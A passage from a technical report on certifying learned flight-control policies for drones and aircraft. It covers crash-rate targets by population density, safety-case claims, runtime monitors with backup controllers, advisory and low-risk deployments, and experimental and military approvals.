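The acceptable crash rate depends on how many people are below. Suppose a falling drone endangers an area of 10 square metres. Over farmland with 10 people outdoors per square kilometre, a crash has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting someone. Over a crowded town centre with 5,000, the chance is about 1 in 20. A limit of 10⁻⁸ per flight hour on the risk of hitting someone would allow one crash every 10,000 flight hours over the farmland, but only one every 5 million over the town.

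By the earlier rule for failure-free testing, showing that a drone meets the farmland target requires about 30,000 flight hours without a crash. A fleet of 100 drones flying four hours a day would fly those hours in 75 days. The same fleet would need about a century for the town target. Collecting direct evidence from real flights is therefore realistic for low-risk drone operations but not for airliners.

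The main claim for the farmland drone is that it loses control no more than once in 10,000 flight hours. It rests on several smaller claims:

| Claim | Evidence | What unfamiliar conditions leave open |
|---|---|---|
| The declared domain describes the planned flights | Route, weather and maintenance records, including combinations of conditions | Variables that nobody listed, such as rain on the propellers |
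| The requirements describe safe flight | A hazard analysis, with limits on tilt, height loss, oscillation and motor heating | Hazards that nobody foresaw |
| The simulator is accurate enough | Its predictions compared with recorded flights, one step at a time | Errors where no flight data exist |
| The policy meets its requirements within the domain | Condition sweeps, stability margins, searches for crashes and real flights | Combinations that no test reached |
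| The drone's computer gives the same commands as the trained network | Comparison of outputs and timing on both | Very little |
| The drone survives leaving the domain | Deliberate tests outside it, including the monitor and parachute | Changes that the monitor misses |
| The evidence stays valid in service | Flight recordings, inspections and new tests after retraining | Slow changes that resemble normal wear |

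The second claim needs limits that a tester can check without knowing how the controller works. For example, they might require that after a gust of up to 8 m/s, the drone never tilts more than 60° and returns to within 10° of its target tilt within two seconds. The training reward may encourage this behaviour, but the tester does not use it to decide whether the drone passes.

The fifth claim is the most conventional. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that training often uses powerful computers and software that are unsuitable for an aircraft, so the version that flies may behave slightly differently from the one that was trained. Developers can compare the two versions on millions of recorded inputs, which is easier with a small policy.

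The claim about leaving the domain is the hardest to support. The FAA regards any output outside the operational design domain as unintended behaviour. *RAPTOR*'s successful flights with mismatched propellers would count as unintended behaviour if the declared domain required matching ones, but they would still be useful evidence that the behaviour was harmless.

A safety budget shows how much evidence this claim needs. Suppose half the permitted losses of control are set aside for flight outside the domain, and the drone leaves its domain once in 100 hours. It may then lose control in at most 1 in 200 of those excursions:

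(0.5 × 10⁻⁴ per hour) / (10⁻² excursions per hour) = 0.005.

Testers need about 600 excursions without a loss of control to demonstrate that rate. Halving the allowance inside the domain also doubles the test flying required there, to 60,000 hours. Testers can produce many excursions deliberately by adding weight, fitting worn propellers or flying in stronger wind. But the 600 excursions have to resemble those that will occur in service, and testers cannot deliberately include conditions they have not thought of.

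A certification case for a classical controller would need most of the same claims as one for a learned policy, since it too could encounter rain that its designers hadn't accounted for. But calculated stability limits can support more of the case for a classical controller, while the case for a learned policy depends more on testing.

### Assuring the policy itself

A developer could try to get the policy approved on evidence about the policy alone, without a monitor. The best argument for this is that the policy could use its full ability. A monitor with a cautious boundary might take control during an unusual recovery that the policy could have completed, and its backup controller might be worse than the policy at flying a damaged aircraft.

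Sherifi proposes organising the evidence around the Overarching Properties, a framework that came out of work by NASA and aerospace companies. The first property, intent, means that the defined behaviour is what people need. The second, correctness, means that the controller behaves as defined in foreseeable conditions. The third, innocuity, means that any part of the controller not needed for that behaviour has no unacceptable effect.

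Innocuity also raises the main objection to this route. In ordinary software, traceability can identify code that serves no requirement, but a policy uses the same weights for the required behaviour and for its behaviour in unfamiliar states. Neither the proofs nor the statistical tests described earlier can rule out harm in those states. For an airliner's inner loop, this objection seems decisive for now. It is weaker for the farmland drone, where real flights could provide evidence that the drone meets the required rate.

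### Confining it behind a certified monitor

With confinement, most of the safety case rests on a conventional monitor and recovery controller, which developers can trace and test under existing standards. Confinement may also make the limits on criticality less of an obstacle. SAE's system development standard, ARP4754, can allow one of two sufficiently independent parts to have a lower assurance level than the whole function. For a function whose failure would be catastrophic, one permitted combination is level A for one part and level C for the other. The first issue of the joint standard will cover levels up to C, but it will still exclude reinforcement learning.

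The developer would have to prove that the monitor is independent of the policy. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA gives a learned component no reduction just because it is part of a larger system. A monitor that used the same faulty sensor as the policy would be weak grounds for requesting a reduction.

Time is a bigger problem for an inner loop. One rotor on the 5-inch racing drone described earlier can produce an angular acceleration of 573 radians per second squared. If that rotor went to full speed unopposed, the drone would tilt by 90° in roughly a tenth of a second, even allowing for motor lag. A monitor that took half a second, as in the earlier altitude example, would act far too late. Heavier aircraft turn more slowly, but an inner-loop monitor still has to judge attitude and rotation as well as height.

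The backup has to be a fast, certified inner-loop controller that can recover the aircraft from the policy's mistakes. The main objection to using the policy is that, if such a controller exists, it could fly the aircraft all the time. A convincing answer requires a measured benefit, such as the policy saving energy or flying more accurately in ordinary conditions. The policy is harder to justify for damage that the backup cannot handle, because the backup would then offer no protection.

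A developer could also leave the certified controller in charge and let the policy add only a small correction. Engineers would then treat the correction as a disturbance of limited size and check that the certified controller can overcome it. This makes the safety case easier but limits the benefit, because a policy that can add only 10% of full elevator movement cannot compensate for losing most of the elevator.

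### Starting with advice or low-risk flights

Limiting the consequences of failure has the best record so far. Collins Aerospace used a compact neural network to recommend cruising altitudes to pilots, replacing an algorithm that needed much more computing. The function was DAL D because pilots could ignore its recommendations. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network and its operational design domain, the training data and process, and test results. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, report that the FAA then approved an issue paper recording how the company could show compliance.

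This is a useful precedent for the kind of evidence an authority might accept, but the issue paper is an agreement on a method, not the certification of a product. The old algorithm could presumably supply the right answer for any test case, and an inner-loop policy has no such reference. Experience with such advisers would help authorities learn to assess networks but provide little direct evidence about stability.

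An inner-loop policy can't serve as an ordinary adviser, because a pilot can't consider 100 recommendations a second. It could run in shadow mode, where the computer records the policy's commands without using them. Engineers would learn whether the commands were smooth, whether the computer kept up and how often alarms occurred, but not whether the policy could keep the aircraft flying. Another controller would determine the states the policy met, so the policy's own mistakes could not build up. The walking robots that failed after a handover show that a policy's performance in another controller's states could be misleadingly good or bad.

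Low-risk flying, such as the farmland drone's, provides better evidence because the policy actually controls the aircraft. The main objection is that this evidence may not hold in riskier places. Flying over a town puts more people at risk and exposes the drone to gusts between buildings that it never met over farmland, so the operator would need both a lower crash rate and evidence for the new conditions. Even so, this seems the most realistic way to start with a small drone, especially if a simple monitor and a parachute limit the damage.

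### Experimental and military flights

An aircraft with an experimental approval can make a particular kind of test flight without meeting every requirement for normal service, under restrictions that protect other people. In the United States, an experimental certificate prohibits carrying passengers or cargo for hire and normally keeps the aircraft away from densely populated areas. European authorities can issue a permit to fly with its own conditions.

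Software that learned from scratch has controlled a Cessna Citation in flight tests, which limited the risk by flying high and testing one axis at a time. Neither authority's first approvals would allow such learning in service. The FAA sees experimental aircraft, drones and cargo flights as good places to gain early experience.

Military services approve their own aircraft. The US services use a handbook of airworthiness criteria, and a designated official can formally accept a remaining risk when the purpose of the flight justifies it. A civil authority approving an airliner cannot weigh a military mission against the safety of its passengers. The X-62A also flew with a safety pilot and automatic disconnection, so approval for its test flights applied to that whole arrangement and would not transfer to the same agent flying alone.

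A small civil drone may be able to fly with a learned inner loop without any authority approving the software or examining the network. The basic US rules for drones below 55 pounds do not require an airworthiness certificate, and Europe has a similar low-risk category with limits on weight, height and distance from people. Flights under these rules can produce valuable operating data, but permission to fly the drone would not count as approval of its controller.
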